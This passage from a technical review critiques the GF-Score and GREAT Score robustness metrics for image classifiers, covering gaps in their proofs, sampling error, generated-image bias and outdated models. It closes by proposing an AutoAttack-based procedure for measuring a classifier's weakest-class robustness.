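The bound for single pictures doesn't hold in general either. Li and colleagues state their theorem for any network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Dividing the logits by a very small temperature before the softmax satisfies that condition and pushes the score of every correctly classified picture towards 1.25. This division changes no predictions, so it can't make the network harder to fool. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.8% could reach an average score of about 1.19 this way. Yet Croce and colleagues report a robust accuracy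 of 0% for such a network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which means that a change within that budget can fool it on every test picture.

The gap in the proof seems to be its use of a lemma about adding random noise to a function's input. GREAT Score feeds random numbers into the image generator, whereas the attacker changes the finished picture. Li and colleagues did compare the score with the C&W attack on 20 generated pictures, and the attack always needed a change larger than the score. This supports using the score as a cautious estimate for the network they tested, but not as a guarantee.

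GF-Score is better understood as a measure of the network's confidence, which often correlates with robustness. How strongly they correlate depends on how the tester scales the network's outputs. Li and colleagues tried four ways of scaling them for the same 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the rank correlation with RobustBench accuracy ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. Shah and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched the models' clean accuracies, which raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.87.

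There is sampling error too. With 95% confidence, Shah and colleagues' formula bounds the error in all K class scores at once by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi \log(2K/0.05)}{4n}}$$

The bound is 0.069 for ten classes of 1,000 pictures each, and 0.41 for 1,000 classes of 50. For the gap between two classes it is twice as large, about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on ImageNet. (A caption in the paper gives about 0.35 for ImageNet, which doesn't match either formula.) Three CIFAR-10 models have measured gaps below 0.14, so the bound can't rule out that their classes are equal. But this is a worst-case bound and the actual errors are probably much smaller, so ordinary standard errors would have been more informative.

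Generated pictures are another source of error. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on generated CIFAR-10 pictures and found higher robust accuracy than on the real test set for all 17 models, in one case 88.6% instead of 74.4%. If the generated pictures are clearer for some classes than for others, those classes may look more robust than they are.

The tested models are also old for a 2026 study. All 22 come from papers from 2019 to 2021, and the numbers of models match those in RobustBench's downloadable collection in 2021. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench now covers 30 ImageNet models and 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks, the most common setting. GF-Score's CIFAR-10 test used only ℓ2 models. Its five ImageNet models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, although the theory behind the score covers only ℓ2.

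The best of those five has a robust accuracy of 38.1% on RobustBench. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured 53.6% for a ConvNeXt model from 2023, using AutoAttack with the same budget on 1,000 pictures. The older model scored 40.0% on those pictures, so the choice of pictures explains little of the difference. GF-Score's results can't show whether the newer models also protect their weakest classes better.

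### A testing procedure

For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, a reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Set aside labelled pictures that played no part in training or in choosing the saved version of the network. Aim for several hundred per class, and split each class at random into two halves.
2. Run AutoAttack on all of them, with the norm and budget that fit the threat. Record for each picture whether the network was right before and after the attack.
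3. Pick the class with the lowest robust accuracy on one half and measure it on the other. Swap the halves and average the results. If there are too few pictures per class, do the same with a group of weak classes.
4. Check the attack on that class and its closest rivals. If Square Attack still fools the network on pictures that survived the gradient-based attacks, or if the network spreads its probabilities very evenly, use more steps, more restarts or rescaled logits.
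5. Report the chosen class's clean accuracy, robust accuracy and standard error next to the overall average. Where some errors do more harm than others, multiply each class's robust error by its harm before picking the class.
6. Repeat the whole test after any retraining or added defence. To compare training methods, repeat it over several training runs.

GF-Score could serve as a quick first check, for instance to decide which of 1,000 classes need more pictures, but it shouldn't replace the attack in the second step.

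No established benchmark seems to rank models by their weakest class. According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench records each model's clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture, place and year of publication, and whether its training used extra data. RobustBench's 2021 paper reports robustness by class, as do papers on individual defences. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, for example, plots it under AutoAttack for every method it compares. Shah and colleagues have released an interactive dashboard for auditing classes, but it uses their scores instead of attack results.
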